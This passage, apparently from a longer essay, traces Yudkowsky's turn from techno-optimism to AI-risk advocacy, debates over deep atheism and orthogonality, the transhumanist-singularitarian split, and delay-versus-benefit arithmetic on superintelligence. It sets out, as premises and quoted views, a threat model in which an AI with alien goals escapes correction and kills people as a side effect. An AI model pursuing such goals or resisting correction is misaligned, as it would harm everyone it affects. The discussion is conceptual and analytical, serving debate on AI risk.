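Yudkowsky had started out closer to Kurzweil. He recalls in *Raised in Technophilia* that his father used to say that if the present system had existed a hundred years earlier, it would have outlawed cars to protect the saddle industry. At nine he read *A Step Farther Out*, in which the science-fiction writer Jerry Pournelle answered people who said the Earth was running out of resources and massive famines were only years away. Yudkowsky grew up thinking he could tell the good guys from the bad guys, and he counted people who wanted to regulate nuclear power out of existence among the bad guys.

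By 2001 Yudkowsky had finished *Creating Friendly AI*, a long design document in which he asked whether creating a superhuman mind would benefit the world. He continued planning to build one. In late 2002, he reviewed his 1997 proposals and worked out that, so far as they were coherent enough to do anything, they would have killed him and everyone else.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, describes how he lost, in stages, his belief that the future must turn out well. At first he thought that the future was indestructible. He then accepted that nanotechnology, the engineering of matter atom by atom, might wipe out humanity, but he still thought that if people survived they would get a superintelligence too clever to go wrong. Next he accepted that making a superintelligence friendly would take work, but he didn't feel that the work could fail. He compares himself to a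 teenager who knows about car accidents but doesn't wear a seat belt. He didn't grasp until 2002 that "Nature was allowed to kill me". His brother died two years later, so grief over that death cannot have caused the change.

He had built careful arguments for going ahead at full speed, which allowed for the risk of a basic mistake and gave reasons for accepting it. He now saw that a good argument for taking a risk does not reduce the risk. He had also said, as other researchers did, that if he slowed down to work on safety, somebody who cared less would get there first. This may have been true, but he realised that he was "not being graded on a curve" and that the best of several projects could still kill everyone.

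So he stopped and told people he was not ready to write code because he didn't yet know how. He lost some standing for this in a field where people respected working programs, or at least companies that promised them.

Yudkowsky wrote this account from memory six years later, to teach a lesson. The collection *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* presents it as an illustration of irrational belief. He had considered the danger before 2002, since he had written in the Principles that superintelligences might break people up for spare atoms. He claims that the thought had not affected what he did, and his conduct supports this. But he admits that he had flinched from telling colleagues he wasn't ready to start coding. A wish for status would explain some of the same conduct without any leftover belief in providence.

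Yudkowsky drew a strict rule from the experience. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* he compares an AI project to walking on ground that might hide a landmine, and concludes that he should have refused to move until he knew it was safe. Nobody knows this about a new drug or a new aeroplane, so it can't be a rule for technology in general. It makes more sense where one mistake would kill everybody, because nobody would be left to learn from it. Even there, the rule doesn't cover what a careful developer should do if others intend to go ahead anyway and their mistake would kill her too.

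### "Beyond the Reach of God"

Yudkowsky published his next essay, *Beyond the Reach of God*, a few days later. He describes it as a thought experiment he invented to smash his own optimism. People in the AI safety community later read it aloud at winter gatherings.

As a young child, Yudkowsky was sure that God would step in if things got bad enough. He never expected God to bring him lemonade from the refrigerator, and he doesn't count that against God, since good parents also refuse some requests. But few loving parents, even those who wanted a self-reliant child, would let a car run over their toddler. People can disagree about how much harm God would allow, but Yudkowsky thinks that anyone who says God would allow any amount is only protecting the belief from disproof.

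Many theologians would reject the child's version because they think God permits horrors in this life for the sake of human freedom and may put them right in the next. One reader made this free-will argument in the comments on *Beyond the Reach of God*, and another answered that Yudkowsky's message was to "act as though God won't save you". The second commenter's reading is better, because Yudkowsky was writing mainly for people who were already atheists.

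He then asked whether someone could escape God's reach by simulating a universe. His example was the Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each either live or dead and each with eight neighbours. All the cells change together, one step at a time, by these rules:

- A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive.
- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive.
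- Every other cell is dead at the next step.

A two-by-two square of live cells on an otherwise empty grid never changes, because each cell has three live neighbours. If someone switches off one cell, the other three still have two live neighbours each and survive, while the empty corner has three and comes alive again, restoring the square in one step. If someone switches off two cells, the remaining two have only one live neighbour each, so they die at the next step and leave the grid empty. The same rules apply in both cases, with no exception for the last two live cells.

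Mathematicians have proved that Conway's Game of Life is Turing-complete, which means a large enough pattern can carry out any computation a computer can. If the right computation would be conscious, as Yudkowsky believes, some enormous pattern of cells would be a person. If a programmer ran such a pattern and the people in it began to suffer terribly, God could intervene by changing the computer's transistors. But Yudkowsky asked what mathematically follows from a given starting pattern and the game's rules. God could not change that answer without doing something logically impossible.

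In the world that answer describes, conscious cows might evolve with no hands to improve their condition, and conscious wolves might eat them without thinking it wrong. People would fall ill because viruses had evolved, not because anyone meant to teach them a lesson. Someone like Genghis Khan might murder a million people, laugh about it, and live more happily than most. His victims would call for help, and whether any came would depend only on which cells were live. Yudkowsky then asks whether this world is starting to sound familiar.

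He thinks that many atheists agree that they live in such a world but don't reason as though they did. They trust in democracy or technology, for example, and assume that it can't lead to a really bad result, or at least not without some good coming of it. He thinks their clever arguments for why the worst can't happen come from a deeper feeling that it isn't allowed, and he objects that there is no one to prohibit it.

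His historical example is less convincing. He suggests that if Hitler's parents had had sex an hour earlier, a different child would have been born and there might have been no Second World War. He suspects that people who insist the war would have happened anyway are refusing to believe that so many deaths could depend on so little. That may be true of some of them, but one reader pointed out that John Maynard Keynes had warned in 1919, when hardly anyone had heard of Hitler, that the Treaty of Versailles was leading to another war. Keynes argued that the treaty ignored economic realities and left whole nations ready to listen to promises of revenge. His argument might be wrong, but it is based on causes, not providence. Another reader observed that if Zimbabwe prints more money, its inflation will rise whatever happens to any particular molecule. So believing that something was bound to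 happen doesn't by itself show that a person believes in secular providence, because they may have other reasons.

Yudkowsky ended with a little hope. People cannot change physics, but they might "put down some padding" by building a superintelligence that would protect them. But they have to build it in the world as it is now, where nobody adjusts the problem to their ability. A twelfth-century peasant could do nothing to escape death, and Yudkowsky thinks a whole planet can be in the same position.

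A hostile reader called Friendly AI a mere reaction to Yudkowsky's departure from Judaism, and told him that there would never be a "magical sky daddy" whatever anyone did. The reader could be right about the motive, but Yudkowsky's view differed from trust in an existing protector. He thought that people had none, would have to build one, and might fail.

### The argument by premise

Stated as premises, the argument goes roughly like this:

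- Everything that happens follows from physical laws and the earlier state of the world.
- Those laws make no exception for outcomes that are terrible, unfair or out of proportion to their causes.
- So the fact that an outcome would be terrible is no reason to think that it won't happen.
- Anyone who says that it can't happen must therefore point to something in the world that would prevent it.

A theist can reject the first premise, but an atheist will find it hard to reject either of the first two. The argument still works if the laws involve chance, as long as the chances are not biased in our favour. I think the argument succeeds, though Yudkowsky overstates it when he writes, "Absolutely anything, good or bad, will happen." Physical laws rule out a great deal, including some terrible things, such as a torture chamber powered by a perpetual-motion machine.

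The argument also does not establish how likely a dreadful outcome is. A fair coin could land heads a hundred times in a row, but the chance is about one in 10³⁰, so nobody should plan for it. Yudkowsky wrote that people who cannot picture a lawful universe in which the dreadful thing happens "aren't yet ready to argue probabilities", so he meant the thought experiment to prepare people for an argument about probabilities that they still had to have.

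In 2016 the economist Bryan Caplan got Yudkowsky to say so more plainly. Caplan thought that "AIs are not automatically nice" was a flimsy reason to worry, since no creature or group is automatically nice. He argued that the premise would be frightening only if it said that AIs have "a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice". Yudkowsky agreed in the comments that "only probabilities matter". Caplan found the stronger premise plausible, but only because he expected governments to build un-nice AIs on purpose, and that prospect scared him no more than the un-nice governments that already existed.

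### The orthogonality thesis and the other premises

The best known of the further premises about AI is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named in 2012. It holds that a mind at almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. In the stock example, a superintelligence fully understands human morality but cares only about making as many paperclips as possible. Yudkowsky had believed the opposite in the 1990s.

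The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the reasoning behind the thesis in *Deep atheism and AI risk* (2024). Intelligence helps a mind learn facts, test arguments and think of new cases. But whenever a mind uses it to overrule one of its aims, it does so to serve another aim it already had. A paperclip maker that thinks harder will find better ways to make paperclips, but the extra thinking need not give it a reason to stop.

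The main opponents are moral realists, who believe that moral truths exist independently of what anyone wants. Some of them might hope that a superintelligence would discover these truths, as it would mathematical ones, and change its goals accordingly. Carlsmith thinks this comes close to theism, because it requires something good outside nature to act on the world through reason. He adds that most realists accept a weaker view, that a machine might know what is good and still not care, much as people agree that they should give money away and then keep it. Realists who accept this weaker view have granted nearly all the premises behind the worry about AI.

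Orthogonality is itself only a claim about what is possible. A superintelligence with terrible goals could exist, but it is a further question whether anyone will build one. To think that AI will probably lead to catastrophe, a person also has to believe something like the following:

- Someone will build a superintelligence.
- The builders will fail to give it goals that are good for people.
- Most of the goals that it might have instead would leave little or no room for people.
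- It will be powerful enough to get its way before anyone can correct the mistake.

All four have to be true, just as every condition for reviving a cryonics patient has to be met. Someone who accepts everything in *Beyond the Reach of God* can still doubt any of the four.

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, defended the second and third on the podcast Clearer Thinking. He said that developing an AI is "a bit like growing an organism", and that developers already get behaviour nobody asked for and have very little ability to make their systems care about good things. If they grow much smarter AIs with similarly alien drives, he expects the AIs to rearrange the world for their own purposes, and people to "die as a side effect". Researchers can test how well developers instil goals in current systems, but it is harder to tell whether the results would still apply to a mind far more capable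 than its testers.

Carlsmith explains the third premise with a box of sand. If someone shakes the box and only a sandcastle counts as good, the result will almost never be good. If all that matters is that nobody suffers, nearly every arrangement of the sand is fine. So before anyone examines the evidence, how likely a good outcome looks depends on how particular one's values are. Yudkowsky's are very particular, since he thinks a future that did not inherit human values in detail would contain "almost nothing of worth". But developers shape an AI's goals by choosing what to train it on and correcting what they dislike, and this should count for something even if they do it badly. Carlsmith himself warns that evidence quickly overrides arguments of this sort. He has a car, for example, even though most arrangements of atoms are not cars.

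### Deep atheism and its critics

Carlsmith calls Yudkowsky's general outlook "deep atheism", which extends the shallow atheist's loss of trust in God to nature and intelligence. A deep atheist expects neither nature nor intelligence to be on our side unless something has made it so. Carlsmith's example of the opposite attitude is Timothy Treadwell, who lived among grizzly bears for years and professed his love for them, until one killed and ate him and his girlfriend.

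The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025), in *Notes on deep atheism*, considers deep atheism an important idea with a misleading name. Someone can believe in God and fear that God is cruel, as C. S. Lewis did after his wife died of cancer. Einstein was an atheist or close to it, but he had extraordinary trust that the universe was orderly and that people could understand it.

Carlsmith distinguishes a rule of reasoning in Yudkowsky's outlook from a set of judgements about trust. The rule is that nobody should dismiss a possibility because it would be too horrible. The judgements are about how far particular things deserve trust, from one's parents to the government agencies that approve drugs. A person could follow the rule perfectly and still conclude that her parents are sane and her civilisation competent. In Carlsmith's view, Yudkowsky often accuses people of breaking the rule when they only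 disagree with his judgements.

Nielsen is more hopeful. He calls himself an "optimistic cosmist", meaning he thinks the universe is indifferent to us but allows a surprising amount of local safety. Bodies have immune systems, and countries have courts and armies. Several billion people will eat enough for most of their lives, learn to read and live past seventy. Evolution even produced friendliness in many mammals, apparently because it is a very good strategy. None of this requires providence, since people can inspect the courts and vaccines they trust. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay added that the laws of nature restrain the wicked too. Hitler had to build tanks before he could use them, which gave the Allies time to prepare.

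These protections are real, and they are good reason to think that an indifferent universe need not be deadly, but they work only against particular threats and up to a limit. The square in the Game of Life recovers from losing one cell but not two. Immune systems that had protected people in the Americas for thousands of years could not cope with smallpox. Friendliness evolved in animals that gained by cooperating, and machines do not share that history, though they do learn from what people have written. Nielsen admits that his optimism may have a similar limit. He takes seriously Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", roughly that many civilisations will eventually discover a technology that destroys them, and he writes that the prospect of superintelligence is testing his optimism.

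The failure of past predictions of disaster is another reason for calm. Famines did not occur on the scale that Pournelle's opponents forecast. Yudkowsky's record is also poor, since in 2001 he expected the Singularity in 2008. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the EA Forum, collects evidence that he made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction at each stage of his career. Its author later commented that a second version would either drop the overall claim about how far people should defer to Yudkowsky or defend it more explicitly.

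A bad forecasting record is a reason to discount someone's estimates, but the premises behind them may still be true. Our survival is also only weak evidence that the risk was low. Suppose the chance of a civilisation-ending war has been 1% in each decade since 1945. The chance of getting through the eight decades since would be 0.99⁸, or about 92%. At 10% per decade, it would be 0.9⁸, or about 43%. Our survival favours the lower figure by only about two to one, which should not greatly reassure someone who had good grounds for the higher one. Nielsen also notes that people can only find themselves in a universe friendly enough to contain them. There is no base rate for machines cleverer than people, because nobody has built one.

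Mistrust can also be a bias. In *Don't Worry*, Anders Sandberg discusses an article by the policy writer Oren Cass, who argued that people who expect climate catastrophe are led to expect the worst by motivated reasoning, which then leads to more motivated reasoning. Cass also argued that they confuse the most extreme forecast with the expected one. Sandberg thought this was relevant well beyond climate. Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* mentions a related complaint from the economist Robin Hanson, that people who worry about AI "other" the machines.

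Carlsmith also found what looks like an example in Yudkowsky's own work. Yudkowsky cites an experiment in which the biologist Michael Wade selected beetles that lived in small populations. Yudkowsky says the adults responded by eating eggs and larvae, especially female larvae. Carlsmith looked up the paper and found that these beetles ate fewer eggs and larvae than the control group, and he found nothing about female larvae in particular. He allows that Yudkowsky may have had another paper in mind. If Yudkowsky was mistaken, he made nature look crueller than the data did, which is the kind of mistake one would expect from a deep atheist.

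Being on guard also takes effort, and the mere possibility of danger does not justify that effort. If a mother says that the ice is safe, her son should check it only if he is likely to judge better than she did. Carlsmith suspects that Yudkowsky too readily assumes that his own judgment is better. Carlsmith writes that one way to have no parents is to "decide that everyone else is ...".

It is also unclear what a person should do after losing trust in the future. One reader told Yudkowsky that this was "exactly how people become conservatives". If history has no direction of its own, many of the social experiments of the last three centuries look rash. The same reader thought the reactionaries had been wrong too, because cheap muskets had made the old feudal order impossible to keep.

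Someone who worries about AI can reply that being wrongly calm is worse than being wrongly afraid, because it may lose us everything rather than years of benefits. This is a good reason to take precautions even if the chance of disaster is fairly low, but it is not a reason to think the chance is high. Concluding that something will happen because it would be terrible is the same mistake as concluding that it won't happen because it would be terrible.

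### Whether believers should worry less about AI

A 2025 essay in the magazine Phi/AI argues that people who believe in a higher power might reasonably fear superintelligence less than an atheist like Yudkowsky does. It treats Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction that superintelligence would kill everyone as a consequence of physicalism, the view that everything is ultimately physical, and compares three alternatives. A Christian God might work a miracle to save people. If our world is a simulation, whoever runs it might step in. Or the universe as a whole might be conscious and gently steer life away from ruin. The essay concludes that anyone who gives these views some weight should lower their estimate of the risk.

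Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman gives physicalism an 80% chance of being true and puts the risk of extinction at 20% if it is. She gives the other 20% to worlds with a protecting power, where she puts the risk at 5%. Her overall estimate is the weighted average, 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 5% = 17%, which is three points lower than if she were certain of physicalism.

But a commenter objected that some higher powers might want humanity gone. By the commenter's count, humanity comes close to extinction twice in the Bible and several times in Greek and Norse myth. Suppose the woman moves a quarter of her 20% to worlds with a hostile power and puts the risk there at 80%. Her estimate becomes 16% + 0.75% + 4%, or about 21%, slightly higher than if she were a convinced physicalist. The essayist admitted leaving out the assumption that no such worlds were on the list, but still thought that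 hardly any plausible view was more dangerous than physicalism.

Any power that protects humanity still allowed the Black Death and the Holocaust. If it limits how much harm it permits, as Yudkowsky's childhood God did, those events were within the limit. The limit might rule out extinction, but nobody has evidence that it does.

None of the premises about AI requires denying God. Carlsmith notes that theists are keen to say that God's goodness does not justify being passive, and he cites the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr, who held that people are creators as well as creatures and must take responsibility for their freedom. A Christian who thinks God lets people live with the results of what they build can accept the whole case for AI risk. The commenter on the Phi/AI essay mentioned two Christians who have warned about AI, Pope Francis and Pope Leo XIV.

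## How transhumanists and singularitarians parted

In 2002 Yudkowsky stopped trusting that the future would turn out well, but his institute and the transhumanist organisations shared conference speakers, and even board members, for about ten more years. The two communities' views on restraining technology diverged more than their organisations did. In 2000 both thought that nobody should hold technology back. By 2025 Yudkowsky wanted governments to stop anyone from building a superintelligence, while Max More thought that stopping would lead to a great many deaths.

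### From one mailing list to several organisations

Most of these people had met on the Extropians list. *The Future Is Extropian*, a summary of an essay by a former director of the Extropy Institute, names More, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson among its leading figures, and traces Bitcoin, prediction markets and the study of threats to human survival to their circle. The essayist presents their own philosophy as a continuation of that tradition, and so has a reason to credit it generously.

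In 2000, the people most interested in superintelligence got a separate mailing list, SL4. In *Positive visions for AI*, Rudolf and Florence trace the AI safety movement to the list's members, who were then aiming for an intelligence explosion and hoped to colonise the universe. Yudkowsky wrote in *The Singularitarian Principles* that singularitarianism grew out of "transhumanist anarchocapitalism", which had grown out of libertarian science fiction.

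The Extropy Institute's board voted unanimously to close it in 2006 and described its mission "as essentially completed". Fight Aging!'s *Chapter's End*, a post by a blogger who had joined the community through the institute's forums, largely agrees, noting that radical life extension was now on the evening news when not long before only small groups had discussed it. In the comments, Simon Young, who had written a transhumanist manifesto, announced a new World Transhumanist Society for people who thought, as he did, that Marxists dominated the World Transhumanist Association.

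Young was mainly attacking James Hughes, a social democrat who had become the association's executive director in 2004. Hughes resigned that November, according to *Leadership changes at the WTA* (2006), mostly to spend more time on the IEET, the think tank he and Bostrom had founded in 2005. The association kept moving toward the mainstream. It had taken the name Humanity+ by December 2008, when the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Job Opening* (2008) carried an advertisement for Humanity+'s next executive director. Fight Aging!'s *Humanity+ Board Elections Underway* (2009) called the renamed organisation "unthreatening", a criticism from a blogger who preferred "suitably outrageous extremes".

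### The disputed election of 2009

*The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030* (Hughes, 2012) gives the best-known account of what happened next. Hughes writes that in 2009 libertarians and singularitarians campaigned to take over the association's board and pushed out the left. Backed by money from the investor Peter Thiel, they then came to dominate the transhumanist community. Hughes calls the singularitarians a "millennialist spinoff sect" that outflanked the mainstream transhumanists after the mainstream had given up the apocalyptic message.

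Hughes knew the events at first hand, but he was on the losing side, and the election results only partly fit his story. Members voted from 12 to 15 January 2009. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Congratulations to the New Humanity+ Board* (2009) lists eight winners. Hughes names one of them, Patri Friedman, as an ally of the campaign. Friedman was a promoter of floating libertarian cities and a grandson of the economist Milton Friedman. But if there was a campaign to remove Hughes's friends, half the seats still went to people his think tank counts as its own (IEET, 2010): George Dvorsky, Mike LaTorra, Mike Treder and Ben Goertzel.

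The larger change came a year later, when the IEET announced on 8 January 2010 that Bostrom, Hughes, Dvorsky and Treder were stepping down from the board. A commenter called this a formal "divorce" between the two organisations. The announcement suggests more that the left withdrew in 2010 than that anyone expelled it in 2009. It doesn't refute Hughes, though, because people sometimes step down after they have already lost.

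Hughes also reports that left-wing members outnumbered libertarians and conservatives by two to one in his surveys, which makes the defeat he describes puzzling. The voting rules may explain it. Only members who paid dues could vote, according to the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *January 2010 Humanity+ Board Elections* (2009), so a small group that turned out could have beaten a large one that did not. Carrico's *James Hughes Flogs for Robot Cult* (2009) instead describes market libertarians as prevalent among transhumanists and supporters of a guaranteed basic income as a tiny minority. I would trust the surveys more, because Carrico was a hostile critic of the whole movement and relied on impressions.

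Singularitarians, meanwhile, were joining the transhumanist organization Humanity+, which members of a breakaway group would not usually do. Six board seats were open in January 2010, and the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Candidates for the 2010-2012 Humanity+ Board of Directors seats* (2010) includes Michael Vassar, then president of the Singularity Institute, and Natasha Vita-More, a designer and former president of the Extropy Institute. LittleSis, an online database, lists Vassar among the people who have held positions at Humanity+.

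### Singularity Institute and Singularity University

Yudkowsky's institute broke most clearly with Kurzweil's followers. In 2006 the institute and Kurzweil had launched the Singularity Summit, an annual conference where well-known scientists and inventors spoke about whatever interested them. Kurzweil then co-founded Singularity University, which opened on a NASA campus in California and charged entrepreneurs tens of thousands of dollars to study new technology and meet investors.

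The Singularity Institute and Singularity University had almost nothing in common except the word "Singularity", according to *The Singularity Wars*, a post by an admirer of the institute. Kurzweil used the word mostly for accelerating change, while Yudkowsky used it for an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky called the university's work "technoyay". Kurzweil sat on the institute's board for some of the years up to 2010, but a commenter who had seen the minutes reported that he did not know it for most of that time.

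33rd Square's *Singularity University Keeps On Acquiring* (2012) reported that the university bought the Summit and the rights to the name "Singularity Institute" in December 2012. This was an ordinary business deal, although Carrico's blog had hosted predictions of cultish behaviour. In its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), the Singularity Institute told supporters that most of the money would go into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team". MIRI (2013) announced its new name on 30 January, explaining that it had agreed to the change to stop people confusing the two organisations. A few weeks later, MIRI described a shift from "movement-building" to technical research.

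Hughes's article came out in the same month as the sale. He counts both Kurzweil and Yudkowsky as Singularitarians and knew that they disagreed about the danger, but his account of a single sect gaining power is hard to reconcile with one half of the sect selling the name to the other.

### From Nonsuppression to a ban

In the Principles, Yudkowsky had asked Singularitarians not to suppress other people's technologies, and he applied this even to a technology that terrified him. He believed that nanotechnology would "inevitably lead to a planetwide and very short war", and he wanted AI to arrive first. Yet he spoke out against banning or regulating nanotechnology. He had four reasons:

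- Bans don't work. If the democracies stopped, rogue states or terrorists would develop the technology instead.
- Suppression invites retaliation. For everyone who loves AI and fears nanotechnology, someone else probably feels the reverse, and if they sabotage each other, less thoughtful people will win. Yudkowsky compared this to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players who each pursue their own advantage both end up worse off.
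- Fear spreads. A law against nanotechnology would prepare the way for a law against AI, so lobbying for one was like dropping a match in a fireworks factory.
- Nobody knows enough. He could not presume to understand the future better than the people developing "dangerous" technologies, and AI might turn out to need hardware that only nanotechnology could supply.

Yudkowsky's rule only barred being the first to use coercion. He supported efforts to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries, and he thought it fair to fight any organisation that tried to suppress your work.

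He also argued for building superintelligence quickly. He wrote that someone would eventually create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that people could choose only which came first. He preferred superintelligence because "at least intelligence can have conscience". Delay, he argued, would leave the same choice to a later generation, while many people then living would die of old age. He wanted his four grandparents, who were all still alive, to survive.

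By the time of the sale, Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, was no longer in a hurry. *The Singularity Wars* describes it as trying to make a good intelligence explosion more likely and a bad one less likely, not as rushing to build anything. In 2023 Yudkowsky argued in *Time* that a proposed six-month pause in training the largest models was much too little. Two years later he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) summarises their proposal as a treaty under which nations would enforce a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. The treaty would have no end date, though Bostrom notes that they seem to want a superintelligence eventually.

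Yudkowsky's early case for building superintelligence quickly assumed that it would have a conscience. Once he expected it to kill everyone by default, he had to count it as a superweapon too, rather than as an alternative to one. This explains why he stopped hurrying, but not why he came to favour a ban, since he had opposed banning nanotechnology even though he believed it would lead to a world war. I think the difference is that in 2001 he saw building AI first as a way out. Someone who sees no way out may reasonably prefer a ban that might fail to no ban.

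Yudkowsky's old objections still need answers. He now answers the one about rogue states by proposing force against them, and he would presumably be glad if fear of AI spread. His argument from ignorance is more interesting because it also counts against developers. In 2001 he demanded humility only of people who wanted to stop a technology, but if nobody can trust their own judgement enough to suppress one, it is hard to see how anyone can trust it enough to build something that might kill everybody.

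### The debate of January 2026

On 9 January 2026, More, Vita-More, Sandberg and Yudkowsky argued about these issues at an online Humanity+ event without a moderator. Peter Voss, an AI entrepreneur, introduced it, and Kurzweil and others opened with short commentaries. In *AI and Human Change*, Vita-More (2025) had invited people to hear four "longtime friends with different views".

The published accounts tend to favor the transhumanists. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) is by a self-described member of "the transhumanist camp" who watched the event on video rather than attending. In *Human+ AI*, Vita-More calls Yudkowsky's position extreme and accuses him of treating speculation as prediction. The fullest account, Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), is an unsigned summary.

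More argued that a ban on advanced AI would also lead to deaths, because everyone alive is dying of ageing and advanced AI might prevent that. He added that only a worldwide authoritarian government could enforce a ban, and that such a government would itself be a catastrophe. He did not claim that AI was safe, but he doubted that many AIs, with different training and under different pressures, would all turn against people.

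Yudkowsky answered this last point by comparing a complicated AI to Bill Gates, who wants many different things but will not give you a billion dollars. "Something with a thousand objectives, none of which is friendly to you", he said, will behave from your point of view as if it had only one. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an AI with varied goals must be kind, but a weaker one to More, who was asking why every AI should lack friendly goals. Yudkowsky's reason is that today's developers grow systems whose workings they cannot inspect, and he expects any such "black box" method to fail in a similar way.

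Sandberg took a position between them. He favoured the "Swiss cheese" model of safety, in which every layer of protection has holes but a disaster happens only if the holes line up. He conceded that this protection would eventually fail and thought the practical question was whether people could add enough layers. Vita-More wanted people to give some weight to what the machines prefer. She said that she and the others had known each other for decades and were "not aligned."

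She also asked Yudkowsky what he would do if a country broke the treaty. He imagined that the United States and China had agreed nobody would build the technology, but North Korea went ahead anyway. The two powers would then bomb North Korea's data centres with conventional weapons, because they feared AI more than a nuclear response.

Yudkowsky has not given up the transhumanist programme, however. He told the panel he had some hope for making people more intelligent, since many people start out friendly and others can check whether they have stayed that way. He could imagine a hundred "extremely paranoid" uploaded people carefully modifying one of the group, watching what happened and working their way up. He thought he and the others had "factual predictive differences here, not value differences". Judging by the debate, this seems mostly right, though More's dread of an authoritarian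 government reflects a value as well as a forecast.

### What a year of delay costs

More's argument about ageing is close to the one Yudkowsky made in 2001, when he wrote that 150,000 people die every day. At that rate, about 55 million people die each year, or about 0.67% of the world's 8.2 billion people. If a successful superintelligence would have prevented those deaths, delaying it by a year saves as many lives in expectation as it loses when the delay lowers the chance of extinction by about 0.67 percentage points. Bostrom's newer figure of 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year, raises that threshold to about 0.76 points.

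This calculation counts only people alive now and assumes that AI would immediately end nearly all deaths. It also slightly exaggerates what the delay has to achieve, because the people who die during the year would have lived only if the AI had turned out well. If launching now carries a 50% risk of killing everyone, it saves 4.1 billion people on average. After a year's wait, 8.138 billion of today's people remain, and saving 4.1 billion of them requires a success rate of 50.38%, so the delay has to cut the risk by only 0.38 percentage points.

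A year of safety work is worth the wait if it removes as little as a hundredth of a 50% risk, but it would have to remove about three-quarters of a 1% risk. Two people can therefore agree on the value of every life and on the arithmetic, yet disagree about waiting because one thinks the machines are much more dangerous.

Bostrom works this out in far more detail in his paper, comparing building a superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If medicine kept everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. If *x* is the chance that the AI kills everyone at once, building it lengthens the average life when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any *x* below about 97%.

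This number depends on the 1,400 years and on comparing building a superintelligence now with never building one. If success gave people only 20 extra years, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom then considers waiting, and assumes that safety research gradually lowers the risk. The best delay is usually a few years or less, but it is longer when the risk starts very high and falls slowly. In many cases, the best strategy in his models is to reach the capability quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full use, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The pause comes late because researchers learn fastest once they have the real system to study.

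The models make waiting look deadlier than it is, at least at first. To get an average of 40 remaining years, Bostrom gives everyone the same 1-in-40 chance of dying each year. That would mean 205 million deaths among 8.2 billion people in the first year, more than three times the 62 million implied by his daily figure. In reality, deaths come later, because most people are not yet old.

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and each year of work removes a tenth of what is left. The delay that saves the most people is then about nine years with Bostrom's death rate and about nineteen with today's actual rate. The right answer is somewhat lower than nineteen, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age.

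Bostrom says his results do not amount to a policy. He leaves out future generations and admits in a note to the online version that the follow-up about them might never get done. In earlier work, he showed that even a very long delay could be worthwhile for their sake if it lowered the risk of extinction. He also lists ways a pause could go wrong. Research might move underground or into the military, or the government enforcing the pause might become totalitarian.

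In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström is not satisfied with these caveats. He objects that Bostrom chose to publish the calculation that favours speed and postpone the one that probably would not. He also doubts that people want what the model assumes. He thinks most would reject even a 1% risk of being killed in 2030 in exchange for the chance to live to 1,000, and Bostrom says nothing about asking them. Häggström would want the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. This seems a stronger objection than the one about future people, because it applies even if only living people count. But the very old and the very ill would gain most from speed, and a majority vote for delay could leave them to die.

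Some transhumanists deny that people must either stop AI out of fear or hurry to collect its benefits. Wood (2023) complained in *The rise of AI* that More had written as if these were the only options. Wood argues elsewhere that biotechnology and existing AI might defeat ageing without a superintelligence. If he is right, most of the harm from delaying superintelligence disappears. Bostrom accepts this logic, and says that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait fifty years for a much safer machine. But neither can promise such a treatment, and without one, people would keep dying of ageing during the delay.

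### Money, politics, priorities or providence

Thiel's money explains little of the split. Hughes calls him the Singularity Institute's principal backer, but also the main funder of the Methuselah Foundation, which pursued the research on ageing that the transhumanists wanted. Most of MIRI's money came later and from other sources. By July 2022, according to the EA Forum, it had received more than $14.7 million from Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker. Such funding let MIRI manage without the transhumanists, but it doesn't explain why MIRI came to want a ban.

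The quarrel between the left and libertarians explains the IEET's departure from Humanity+ fairly well. It does not explain the split between More and Yudkowsky, who both came out of libertarian circles and whose allies, by Hughes's account, were on the same side in 2009. Hughes suggests that the Singularity appeals to libertarians because they think it will arrive without government help, and he criticises singularitarians for preferring a technical fix to public policy. Yudkowsky has since called for about as much public policy as anyone could, and More objects to it much as an Extropian would have in 1995. Politics divides them now, but Yudkowsky's view of treaties seems to follow from his view of the danger.

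A difference in priorities fits the dates of the split better. In a 2007 discussion on Carrico's blog, a defender of the Singularity Institute who signed as "Utilitarian" wrote that they did not share the libertarian or Extropian ideologies. Bostrom's argument for putting the risk of extinction first had convinced them, so they gave less weight to near-term well-being. Someone with these priorities would see a conference about exciting technology as mostly a distraction. The institute acted on the same priorities when it sold the Summit and put most of the proceeds toward Friendly AI. Bostrom, too, had set up a programme on global catastrophic risks at Oxford before he left the Humanity+ board.

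Secular providence, the belief that the future must turn out well, probably mattered more to Yudkowsky's own change of mind than to the split between organisations. He lost it seven years before an ally of his institute could have taken over anything, and he went on sharing a conference with Kurzweil for most of that decade. Some transhumanists seem to have kept the belief. The Mindplex writer believes that "the future belongs to AGI and ASI" and advises people to make peace with this, which is close to resignation to God's will. More himself has written that transhumanists cannot believe we are doomed. But his case in January rested on deaths from ageing and the dangers of a world government, and a person could accept it while thinking a good outcome unlikely. Bostrom argues for moving fairly quickly without assuming that the machines will spare us.

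## Believers among the transhumanists, and their religious critics

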